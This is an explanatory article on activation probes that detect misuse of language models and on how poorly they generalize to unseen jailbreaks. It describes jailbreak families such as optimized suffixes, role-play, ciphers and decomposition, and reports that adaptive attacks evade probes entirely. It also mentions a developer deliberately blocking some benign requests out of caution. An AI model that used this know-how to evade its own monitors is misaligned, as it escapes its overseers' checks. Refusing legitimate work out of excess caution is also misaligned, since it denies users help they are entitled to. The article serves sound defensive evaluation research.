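# How well activation-based misuse detectors generalize to unseen jailbreaks

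## Activation probes, jailbreaks and the measures of a detector

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and scores some property of the text the model is processing. The technique dates to 2016, when Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear classifiers to study the intermediate layers of neural networks. Developers of large language models now train probes to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They also train the models to refuse such requests, but the refusals often fail against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current refusal training not robust enough to rely on, so they turn to monitoring, which uses extra systems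 to check requests while the model is in use.

### From text to a score

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The model assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from its previous value and the vectors of the tokens before it, so "bank" gets a different vector after a phrase about a river than after a phrase about a loan. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. A 200-token prompt in a 40-layer model produces 8,000 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long.

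To build a probe, a developer picks a layer, often one near the middle of the stack, and fits a classifier to the activations there. The basic version is logistic regression. Write x for the activation, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a single number, the offset. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the offset:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

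The result z can be any number. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and the system flags the input if p exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and an offset of −0.5. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and p is about 0.73. The system would flag this input at a threshold of 0.65 but not at 0.9.

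The probe learns its weights from labelled examples. The penalty is −ln p for each harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for each benign one, so a score of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31 if the prompt was harmful and 1.31 if it was benign. Training adjusts w and b until the average penalty stops falling. The language model stays fixed, so a developer can retrain the probe without changing how the model answers. Since a prompt has many tokens, the probe also needs a pooling rule, such as taking the mean, to combine the per-token scores into one.

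A linear probe's weights define one direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along that direction. A jailbreak that moves the activation backwards along it lowers the score, even if the underlying request is just as harmful.

### Why developers use them

Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. The alternative is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies inputs or outputs as harmful, which has to process all the text again. Kramár and colleagues note that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed to produce its answer, so the only new work is the multiplication and addition described above.

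*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the compute needed for a probe with that needed for a separate guard model. It assumes that Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has 46 layers and activations 4,096 numbers long. A probe that uses every layer at once, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, would take about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a guard model would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Even if the assumed dimensions were off by a factor of two, the probe would still take far less compute.

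A second, more contested argument concerns robustness. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that an attacker can craft inputs that trick a model's final output but will find it much harder to manipulate its internal representations. This is somewhat plausible, because a model that gives a useful answer to a disguised request must have identified the real request. But only actual attacks can test the claim, and Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the prompt in response to the defence.

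Both companies nevertheless report using probes in their products. According to Kramár and colleagues, Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as cyber-related to a separate classifier.

### The attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same way of disguising or delivering the harmful request. Seven families come up repeatedly in research on probes.

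- Optimized suffixes: a search algorithm finds a string of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes the model more likely to comply when the attacker adds it to the end of a request.
- Role-play and fiction frames: the attacker presents the request as part of a story, or asks the model to answer in the voice of a character.
- Persuasive rewording: the attacker restates the request with the kind of appeal that sways people, such as a claim to authority or to a good cause.
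- Translation: the attacker writes the request in another language, often one that is rare in the model's safety training.
- Encoding: the attacker writes the request in a cipher or an unusual character scheme that the model is able to decode.
- Gradual escalation: the attacker opens a conversation with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over several turns.
- Decomposition: the attacker splits a harmful task into pieces that each look innocuous, and puts the answers together afterwards.

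A suffix, a story, a persuasive appeal, a translation or a cipher changes how a request is presented, but the request is still in the prompt, and a good enough detector could in principle find it. Escalation and decomposition are harder to reason about, because there may be no message that anyone would call harmful on its own. When external testers at Trajectory Labs attacked the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic counted 11 candidate breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy individually allows. The testers did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any of their tasks.

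Real attacks also mix families. An attacker can put a story into another language, or spread an encoded request over several turns.

### Measuring a detector

The table below shows ten invented prompts and the score an invented probe gives each one. Six are attacks, from two families, and four are benign. One of the benign prompts is a hard negative, meaning it closely resembles a harmful prompt.

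| Prompt | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with an optimized suffix, first version | attack | 0.95 |
| Harmful request with an optimized suffix, second version | attack | 0.90 |
| Harmful request with an optimized suffix, third version | attack | 0.85 |
| Harmful request inside a short story | attack | 0.70 |
| Question about how detectives solved a historical poisoning | benign (hard negative) | 0.60 |
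| Harmful request inside a film script | attack | 0.50 |
| Harmful request inside a role-play | attack | 0.40 |
| Request for a soup recipe | benign | 0.20 |
| Algebra homework | benign | 0.10 |
| Holiday plans | benign | 0.05 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the system flags at a given threshold, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign inputs that it flags at the same threshold. With the threshold at 0.65, the probe flags four of the six attacks and none of the benign prompts, for a detection rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of zero. With the threshold at 0.35, it flags all six attacks but also the benign question about the detectives, which raises the false-alarm rate to 25%. A stricter threshold generally produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

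AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates attacks from benign inputs, and it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every attack above every benign input gives 1. The 6 attacks and 4 benign prompts here form 24 pairs, and the attack scores higher in 22 of them. The two exceptions are the film script and the role-play, which both score below the question about the detectives. The AUROC is therefore 22/24, or about 0.92.

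At the strict threshold of 0.65, the detector catches all three suffix attacks but only one of the three fiction frames. An attacker who knows this has no reason to use suffixes. The overall detection rate of 67% is an average over the mix of attacks the tester chose, and attackers can choose a different mix.

Another weakness of AUROC is that it weighs all false-alarm rates equally, from 0% to 100%, though no developer would run a misuse detector that flagged half of its ordinary users. A detector that catches no misuse below a 1% false-alarm rate and all of it above that rate has an AUROC of 0.99, but it is useless at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, reject ordinary AUROC because it is unreliable at low false-alarm rates. They also found the detection rate at one fixed false-alarm rate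 too noisy, so they used a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

Low false-alarm rates matter because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million benign prompts and 100 attacks a day. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% raises 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred points to an attack. To account for this, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds with a rule that gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the classifiers they compared so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Checking a target that low takes at least thousands of benign prompts. The table has only four, so the false-alarm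 rate can only move in steps of 25 percentage points.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alarm triggers. A legitimate user gets no answer if it triggers a refusal, but may notice nothing if it only sends the prompt to a classifier that needs more compute. In the second case, the developer can set a looser threshold. Some developers accept refusals of legitimate requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its cyber classifiers, a band of benign and low-risk requests that it blocks out of caution, which it widened for Claude Fable 5 compared with earlier models.

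The pattern in the ten prompts also appears in published tests. In the Gemini study, a simple linear probe missed 13.7% of plain harmful cyber prompts. At the same threshold, it missed 70.5% of those prompts after the researchers applied publicly known jailbreaks to them. The probe the team selected for further experiments missed only 2.4% of the jailbroken prompts, so not every probe's performance drops this much.

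The middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of several jailbreak defences used together, did worse. On undisguised prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests. At the same threshold, it blocked none of 300 prompts modified by an adaptive attack. The attack lowered a prompt's score by 66.4 points on average, and the highest score among the 300 was −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2. An adaptive attack is a harsher test than a new family of jailbreaks that was not aimed at the probe, so this result is close to a worst case. The failure was not evident from the AUROC of 0.933, which was measured only on unmodified prompts.

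Because probes depend on the attacks used to train them, developers try to collect a wide range. For their work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, some of them rewritten as jailbreak templates, in other languages or in ciphers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes classifiers whose training data the company kept extending with attacks from automated red teamers, which are programs that search for jailbreaks. Such collections contain only attacks that have already been found or generated, but a detector must also judge later ones. The open question is how much of its measured detection rate holds for those later attacks.

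## What makes an attack unseen, and how transfer is tested

A new attack can differ from a detector's training data in several ways, and a detector that handles one difference may fail on another. The table lists six kinds of novelty that a probe could encounter if its training attacks were all English-language stories containing a question about weapons.

| What is new | Example | Test that measures it |
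|---|---|---|
| Wording | Another story of the same sort, from the same collection | Random train-test split |
| Dataset | Stories with weapons questions that a different team collected | Leave one dataset out |
| Attack family | A weapons question in a cipher | Leave one family out |
| Topic of harm | A story with a question about fraud inside | Leave one topic out |
| Language or medium | A story in Swahili, or a spoken one | Separate test set in that language or medium |
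| Adaptation | A story that the attacker rewrote until the probe no longer flagged it | Adaptive red teaming |

These kinds overlap. Translation, for example, brings a new language and is also an attack family in its own right.

The most common test is a random train-test split. The researcher pools and shuffles all the prompts, trains the detector on perhaps 80% and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this, usually five times, so that every prompt is tested once. Shuffling spreads every dataset, family, topic and language across both parts, so the test prompts differ from the training prompts only in wording. A random split therefore tests only how well a detector handles new wording, not the other items in the table.

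To test the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues put each prompt in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and used publicly known jailbreaks only in the test set. Their linear probe's high miss rate on jailbroken prompts therefore measures transfer to unseen jailbreak families.

### How templates leak across a random split

Many jailbreaks consist of a reusable template and a payload, the harmful request that the attacker inserts into it. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a small language model separated the two parts correctly in 95% of test cases. Both attackers and dataset builders can put any request into any template.

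Suppose a collection combines three templates with four harmful requests, A to D, to make 12 attack prompts. A random split puts nine of them into the training set and three into the test set:

| Request | Fiction frame | Claim of authority | Gibberish suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | train | test | train |
| B | train | train | train |
| C | test | train | train |
| D | train | train | test |

No test prompt has an exact copy in the training set, but all three templates occur there. This would be true of any shuffle, because each template has four prompts and the test set holds only three, so at least one prompt from each template stays in the training set. A probe that has learned to recognise the templates and nothing about harm would flag all three test prompts. If the benign prompts are ordinary questions without templates, it would also raise no false alarms, so its AUROC would be 1.

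When the same probe is trained only on the fiction frames and authority claims, it detects none of the four suffix prompts. Holding out request D instead would not have exposed this problem, because its prompts use the same three templates as the rest. To test a new template and a new request together, the researcher has to train on the six prompts that involve neither the suffix nor request D, test on the one prompt that combines them, and discard the other five. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a study of attacks that extract confidential text from a model, has separate test sets for new content, new attack templates, and both together.

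Removing duplicates doesn't solve this, since no two of the 12 prompts are identical. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses two splits. One is a random split over nine sources, with a check that no text occurs on both sides. In the other, five whole sources appear only in the test set. Requests can leak in the same way as templates. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares classifiers that judge model replies, and each question occurs up to 16 times in its data because 16 models answered it. The researchers put all rows with the same question on the same side of the split so that a classifier could not score well by memorising questions.

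A large collection of prompts can also be much less varied than it looks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined the published prompts for a suffix attack named SAA and found that they all contained the same underlying request, with little varying except the suffix. To check whether this had distorted their results, they put 850 different requests into the SAA template. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with a stored bank of harmful and benign examples, flagged 11.4% of the original prompts on Llama 2 and 11.2% of the new ones. The repeated request made little difference in this case, but the original data alone could not have shown that.

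### Leaving a dataset or a family out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing keeps an entire dataset away from training. With 17 datasets, a careful version goes like this:

1. Compute the activations for every prompt, and remove prompts that occur in more than one dataset.
2. Set one dataset aside.
3. Choose the layer, the pooling rule and any other settings with the remaining 16 datasets. The safest way is to repeat the whole procedure inside them: train on 15, test on the sixteenth, rotate, and keep the settings with the best average.
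4. Train the probe on the 16 datasets with those settings, keeping some of their benign prompts back. Use these benign prompts as the calibration set for the threshold.
5. Score the dataset from step 2 once, and record the results at that threshold.
6. Start again with the next dataset, until each has had its turn.

This requires training 17 final probes, plus 272 (17 × 16) for each layer considered in step 3. Training this many probes is practical with logistic regression because the language model processes each prompt only once.

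The rule in step 3 matters because results on unfamiliar data can change abruptly with the layer. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. On a left-out dataset of emails, code and tables containing malicious instructions, the probe's accuracy was 63% at the last layer and 7% at layer 19. Picking a layer after seeing these results would amount to tuning the probe on the test set. Tehabsim and colleagues avoided this by selecting their linear probe's layer through cross-validation on 1,600 plain harmful and benign prompts, without using any of the twelve attack families in their evaluation. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), which covers jailbreaks with safe-looking words and dangerous physical results, has a milder problem. It selects the layer with the best average accuracy over five training folds and notes that this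 is not a fully nested selection. The accuracy on those folds is therefore likely to be a little too high.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they set thresholds. In Fomin's data, the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so a researcher who looks up the best value for each dataset will report performance that a deployed system could not reach. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a statistical test of whether a stream of attacks comes from any known source. They set their thresholds on the known sources alone and fixed all settings before they looked at the unseen one.

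A random seed is a number that fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as a probe's starting weights or which examples it trains on. When Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 seeds on the model Mistral-7B, its detection rate on SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, while its overall AUROC barely changed. The seeds in MTK's published code ranked first by average AUROC on three of the four models and second on the other. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose them. Training many probes and keeping the best, as Kramár and colleagues did, is legitimate if the probes are compared on validation data. Otherwise, the fair figure is the average over seeds, with its spread.

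Leave-one-family-out testing follows the same steps with attack families as the groups, but it is harder to do well because every attack needs a family label. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, labelled a small set of jailbreaks by hand and used a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was just over 80% accurate, so some prompts of the "unseen" type probably stayed in the training data. Their detector, a text classifier rather than a probe, caught 98.3% of jailbreaks under random splits and between 92% and 100% of each left-out type. It did worst on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others. Three of the other four types belonged to one broader group, so leaving out any one of them still left close relatives in training.

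*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports the highest scores of this kind. Its detector caught on average 99.98% of attacks from a left-out family, with no false alarms. But all four families had the same goal, to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, and a leave-one-family-out score depends heavily on how much the left-out family differs from the others.

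### "When Benchmarks Lie"

Fomin's study is the most detailed comparison of random splits with leave-one-dataset-out testing for probes. It covers 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes, such as an email. Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 to hold out in turn. The main probe was a logistic regression on the activation of the last token in the user's message.

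| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 AUROC points (one point is 0.01), although the gap calculated from the smallest model's scores is 16.9. The cross-validation scores are almost identical across models, even though probes on the two Qwen models transfer much worse. Conventional test sets didn't reveal the problem either, since the Llama probe reached 0.997 on the official test splits that come with six of the datasets. Fomin also picked the layer with the best leave-one-out accuracy for each model, except for Llama, where the chosen layer was within half a point of the best, so the scores in the right-hand column may be slightly inflated.

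Results for single datasets varied much more than the averages. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections delivered through software tools, when that set was absent from training. The Qwen-3.5-2B probe flagged 0%. The Llama probe caught 55.8% of a multilingual jailbreak set and 42.8% of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. False-alarm rates on benign text also varied, from 0.4% on a collection of simple instructions to 17.4% on a left-out collection of company emails. When Fomin tightened the threshold to a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the probe detected 20.4% of jailbreaks.

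A dataset left out of training can still belong to a family the detector was trained on. AdvBench and HarmBench are both sets of plain harmful requests, and when Fomin left out one, the other stayed in training. Leaving out both at once cut accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out both jailbreak datasets at once lowered accuracy on them only from 70.8% to 69.8%, which suggests that training on one had not helped much with the other.

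Fomin examined whether the drop in accuracy came from dataset shortcuts, features that identify where a prompt came from. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe that recognises one of them can infer the label. A classifier trained on the same activations identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time. But single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of both labels.

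To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero, each ideally standing for one concept. A probe trained on those features gives each a weight. Fomin retrained it with each dataset left out in turn and measured how much of the original weight survived in the worst case:

retention = the smallest value of (weight without the dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

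Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 were dataset shortcuts, with a retention of 0.5 or less. When Fomin removed all 14, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Six other standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets or training the probe to ignore a prompt's origin, also failed to close the gap. One of them, deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset, made the results 1.75 points worse. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the information about a prompt's origin seems to lie partly in the same directions as the information about harm.

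*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) studies whether a short classification instruction after the prompt helps a probe. David and Fomin restate the gap as 8 to 16 points and say that the dataset shortcuts did not causally account for it. However, the experiment ruled out only 14 particular features, not dataset-specific information in general, and the gap remains unexplained.

Some of the drop from cross-validation to leave-one-out may come from how Fomin computed the AUROC. The leave-one-out figure ranks prompts from 17 different probes in a single list, so if one probe's scores run high, its benign prompts can rank above another probe's attacks. This affects cross-validation less because its five probes train on nearly the same data. David and Fomin warn of such offsets in their results and rely on differences between conditions instead of absolute scores. But the offsets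 can't explain the misses on HarmBench or the multilingual jailbreaks, because each of those results comes from a single probe.

Fomin also states that the method doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who adapts. If the datasets share construction methods, it also understates how much a deployed probe's performance would drop.

### Flagged attempts and prevented harm

A detection rate counts every flagged attack prompt, including old jailbreaks the model would have refused anyway. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks, 50 of which would get harmful help from the model without a detector. A detector that flags 900 of the 1,000 has a detection rate of 90%. If its 100 misses include 40 of the 50 working attacks, it stops only 20% of the working attacks. If they include just two, it stops 96%.

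Successful attacks can be a small minority of jailbreak attempts, even when the model doesn't refuse. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges of whether a jailbreak succeeded. One of its test sets contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak prompts, none of them refusals, and human annotators labelled only 73 as successful. The judges also overcount successes. More than a third of the replies that one widely used judge marked as successful were failures according to the human annotators. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 replies that another judge had marked as harmful, and only three met their stricter standard of harm that someone could act on. They therefore report their detection rates as shares of attack prompts and make no claim about harm prevented.

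Qian and colleagues come closer to measuring prevention by replaying recorded attacks on Llama 2 and counting only the 1,729 that had originally succeeded. MTK blocked 39.7% of these, and Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier, blocked 30.4%. Another option is to label failed attacks as a separate class, as in the dataset for *DriftNet* (2026), a detector of prompt injections against AI agents, where 1,500 of the 12,536 records are failed attacks. Failed attacks can still be worth flagging, since they may help an operator decide which accounts to watch.

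### The choice of benign inputs

Every AUROC and false-alarm rate depends on the benign inputs used to measure it, and changing those inputs can move a result as much as changing the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of their linear probe for a target false-alarm rate of 5% twice, first on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and then on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. With the same probe and attacks, the average detection rate over the twelve attack families on Llama 2 was 95.4% with the Dolly threshold and 70.5% with the ToxicChat one. On Vicuna, another open model, it fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. The real users' prompts scored higher than the curated ones, so a higher threshold was needed to keep their false-alarm rate at 5%.

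The AUROC can also mislead when the attacks come from one source and the benign prompts from another, because a probe can do well by separating the sources. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* includes an early-layer probe that separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866. The same problem arises when translated attacks are compared with benign prompts in English, since a probe can separate them by language alone.

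David and Fomin scored the attacks from every left-out dataset against one shared pool of benign prompts, so that differences in results between datasets reflect the attacks. Without the added instruction, their Llama probe reached an AUROC of 0.917 on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 18.0% of them.

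## Harmful intent and the marks of an attack

When a probe misses an unseen attack family, one possible reason is that it never learned to detect harm at all. Training rewards a probe for using any property of the activations that goes with the malicious label. Three such properties are common:

- Harmful intent: the prompt asks for help with something harmful, however the sender words it.
- Attack marks: the prompt has features of a jailbreak's disguise, such as a role-play frame or an odd suffix, whatever it asks for.
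- Imminent refusal: the model is about to decline the request.

A crude jailbreak that fails combines harmful intent, a disguise and a refusal, so a probe trained on many such prompts could learn to detect any of the three. A probe that relies on refusal could then miss successful jailbreaks, which the model doesn't refuse, and one that relies on disguise could miss blunt harmful questions.

Training labels often don't separate harmful intent from the marks of an attack. The prompts that David and Fomin label malicious include 920 plain harmful requests, 3,034 jailbreaks and more than 3,200 prompt injections. An injection doesn't have to ask for anything dangerous, and might only tell the model to reply in rhyme.

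A single detection rate for such a mixture can hide large differences. At a threshold of 0.9, Fomin's probe flagged 64.7% of plain harmful requests, compared with 97.4% for Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. Their false-alarm rates were similar (3.7% and 3.0%). But on jailbreaks, the probe's detection rate was 30.6 percentage points higher than Llama Guard's. Prompt Guard, which Meta built to recognise attacks on a model rather than harmful topics, flagged only 36.7% of plain harmful requests.

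Some labels record a third property, whether the attack worked. Active monitoring, a detection method in *JailbreaksOverTime*, pairs a suspect prompt with other harmful requests and checks whether the model complies. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output but 81.5% of all attempts. Its designers did not aim to catch failed attempts, so 95.9% is the fairer figure for their purpose.

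### The two-by-two grid

Crossing the request (harmful or benign) with its presentation (plain or disguised) gives four kinds of prompt. An ideal detector of each property would treat them as follows:

| Prompt | Detector of harmful intent | Detector of attack marks | Detector of imminent refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain benign | passes | passes | passes, unless the model refuses by mistake |
| Plain harmful | flags | passes | flags if the model refuses |
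| Disguised benign | passes | flags | flags if the disguise provokes a refusal |
| Disguised harmful | flags | flags | flags only if the jailbreak fails |

Many evaluations use only plain benign prompts and disguised harmful ones. A detector of harmful intent and a detector of attack marks give the same results on both, so distinguishing the detectors requires plain harmful prompts or disguised benign ones.

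WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with replies, covers all four rows. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how it was built. GPT-4 first wrote 50,050 plain harmful prompts and 50,050 plain benign ones that resemble unsafe prompts in their keywords or topics. The disguises draw on about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics, extracted from real chatbot logs and grouped into some 5,700 distinct tactics. Language models then rewrote the plain harmful prompts, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each, and filters removed results that had drifted off topic or no longer posed a risk. This left 82,728 disguised harmful prompts. A similar process turned the benign prompts into 78,706 disguised benign ones. Since the dataset includes disguised prompts of both kinds, a probe trained on all of it can't infer the label from the disguise alone.

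In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) trained such a probe and published its results for each cell. The probe is a six-layer neural network that assigns a prompt to one of the four cells using the final-layer activation of the prompt's last token in Llama 3.1-8B. A prompt counts as flagged in the table if the probe put it in either harmful cell.

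| Cell | Test prompts | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain benign | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Plain harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Disguised benign | 210 | 55 | 26.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 2,000 | 1,837 | 91.9% |

The probe was perfect on plain prompts and much weaker on disguised ones. Its false-alarm rate over all 1,210 benign prompts was 4.5%, but the 1,000 easy ones keep that average low. The probe also told plain prompts from disguised ones with 99.24% accuracy, but length alone would separate most of them, since the plain test prompts averaged 15 to 20 tokens and the disguised ones 142 to 191. The test disguises came from the same pool of tactics as the training disguises, so the 91.9% result doesn't measure transfer to an unseen jailbreak family.

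The disguised cells are also hard for other detectors. *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model, reports results for its fast screening classifier on 2,000 disguised harmful and 210 disguised benign prompts from WildJailbreak. At one threshold, the classifier caught 95.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 16.2% of the benign ones. At a stricter threshold, it caught 88.9% and flagged 6.7%. With only 210 benign prompts, each one shifts the false-alarm rate by almost half a percentage point.

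WildJailbreak also tested the effect of leaving cells out of the training data. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, so the results concern the model's own refusals and not a probe, but the model can confuse disguise with harm in the same way. Trained on all four cells, the model refused 1.6% of disguised benign prompts and gave harmful help on 1.7% of disguised harmful ones. Trained without the benign cells, it refused 54.4% of the disguised benign prompts. Trained only on plain prompts, it gave harmful help on 57.5% of the disguised harmful ones.

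### Training on jailbreaks alone

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, used prompts with only two labels, jailbreak and benign. For each layer, they collected the activations and the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. They stacked the numbers for all prompts into a three-dimensional block X, indexed by prompt n, token position t and entry k of the activation. Tensor decomposition then approximated the block as a sum of 20 simple components:

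X[n, t, k] ≈ a₁[n]·b₁[t]·c₁[k] + … + a₂₀[n]·b₂₀[t]·c₂₀[k]

Each prompt n thus gets 20 numbers, a₁[n] to a₂₀[n], and a small classifier predicts the label from them.

Kadali and Papalexakis report high F1 scores, which combine the share of jailbreaks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, on all eight models they tested. Jailbreak and benign prompts became separable in the models' early layers. Three of the models were base models, which were not trained to refuse, and another was a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose makers had disabled its refusals. The classifier therefore can't depend on the model being about to refuse. It could still depend on the harmful request or on the way the jailbreak disguises it, and the labels don't distinguish between the two.

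They then used the classifier to interfere with attacks on the version of Llama without refusals. Whenever a layer's jailbreak score exceeded 0.7, the system skipped that layer. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 and left 92 intact. Garbled output counted as a successful defence, so these figures measure disruption rather than detection.

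The 100 test jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks. Most prompts in both sets are persona overrides, role-play frames or explicit instructions to ignore safety rules. Even so, most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through were persona or role-play prompts. Neither set contains optimized suffixes or attacks that another model has refined over several attempts. Kadali and Papalexakis propose adding prompts from such families to the training data in future work, which would extend the detector's coverage but wouldn't test it on an unseen family.

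Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to detect the framing that disguises a harmful goal. They built 6,269 prompts by having GPT-4.1 vary the framing of a fixed goal or the goal within a fixed framing. They then trained a small network to split each activation into a goal part and a framing part. Their detector, FrameShield, flags a prompt if its framing part is unlike those of about 1,200 benign prompts. The better of its two versions reached accuracies between 74% and 94% across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier activation-based detector. Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield should generalize to unseen goals because it relies on framing. However, the separation is far from complete. On Llama 3 8B, a prompt's framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing part, and its goal explained 18%.

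### Hard cases

A detector of attack marks that flags role-play raises a false alarm on a benign request, such as a playwright asking a model to speak as a poisoner who regrets the crime, with no mention of any method. Testing for this requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the request. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses four frames, including a military intelligence scenario and a historical case analysis, and places either a harmful request or a benign counterpart in the same position. The counterparts keep the topic and the format of the answer but drop the harmful objective. They are hard to write well. Two pairs were known to be defective, one of them because its "benign" request was still harmful, and nobody had independently validated the rest.

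If someone asks outright for help with a poisoning, a jailbreak detector that lets the prompt through is correct by its own definition, since the sender didn't disguise the request. But a developer who relies on that detector to catch misuse would still count this as a failure.

A system administrator and a criminal may ask the same dual-use question, such as how a known software flaw lets an outsider run commands on a server. If they type the same words in the same context, the model computes the same activations, and any probe gives both prompts the same score. "Harmful intent" can therefore only mean intent that can be inferred from the text, and the label for a dual-use question comes from a policy on which answers are too risky to give.

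Probes also respond to surface cues, flagging benign prompts whose wording sounds dangerous. The harmful-request probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts in an independent test set.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied whether a model's internal signal of harm is the same as its decision to refuse. They used three chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat software adds a few special tokens after the user's message to mark its end. They compared the activation at the last token of the user's message with the activation at the last added token. Removing the added tokens reduced the share of plain harmful requests that Llama 3 refused from 96% to 58.9%.

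At each position, they separately averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to each prompt the model had mishandled, meaning harmful ones it answered and harmless ones it refused. Most mishandled prompts were closer to the average that matched their actual harmfulness at the end of the user's message, but closer to the one that matched the model's response at the last added token.

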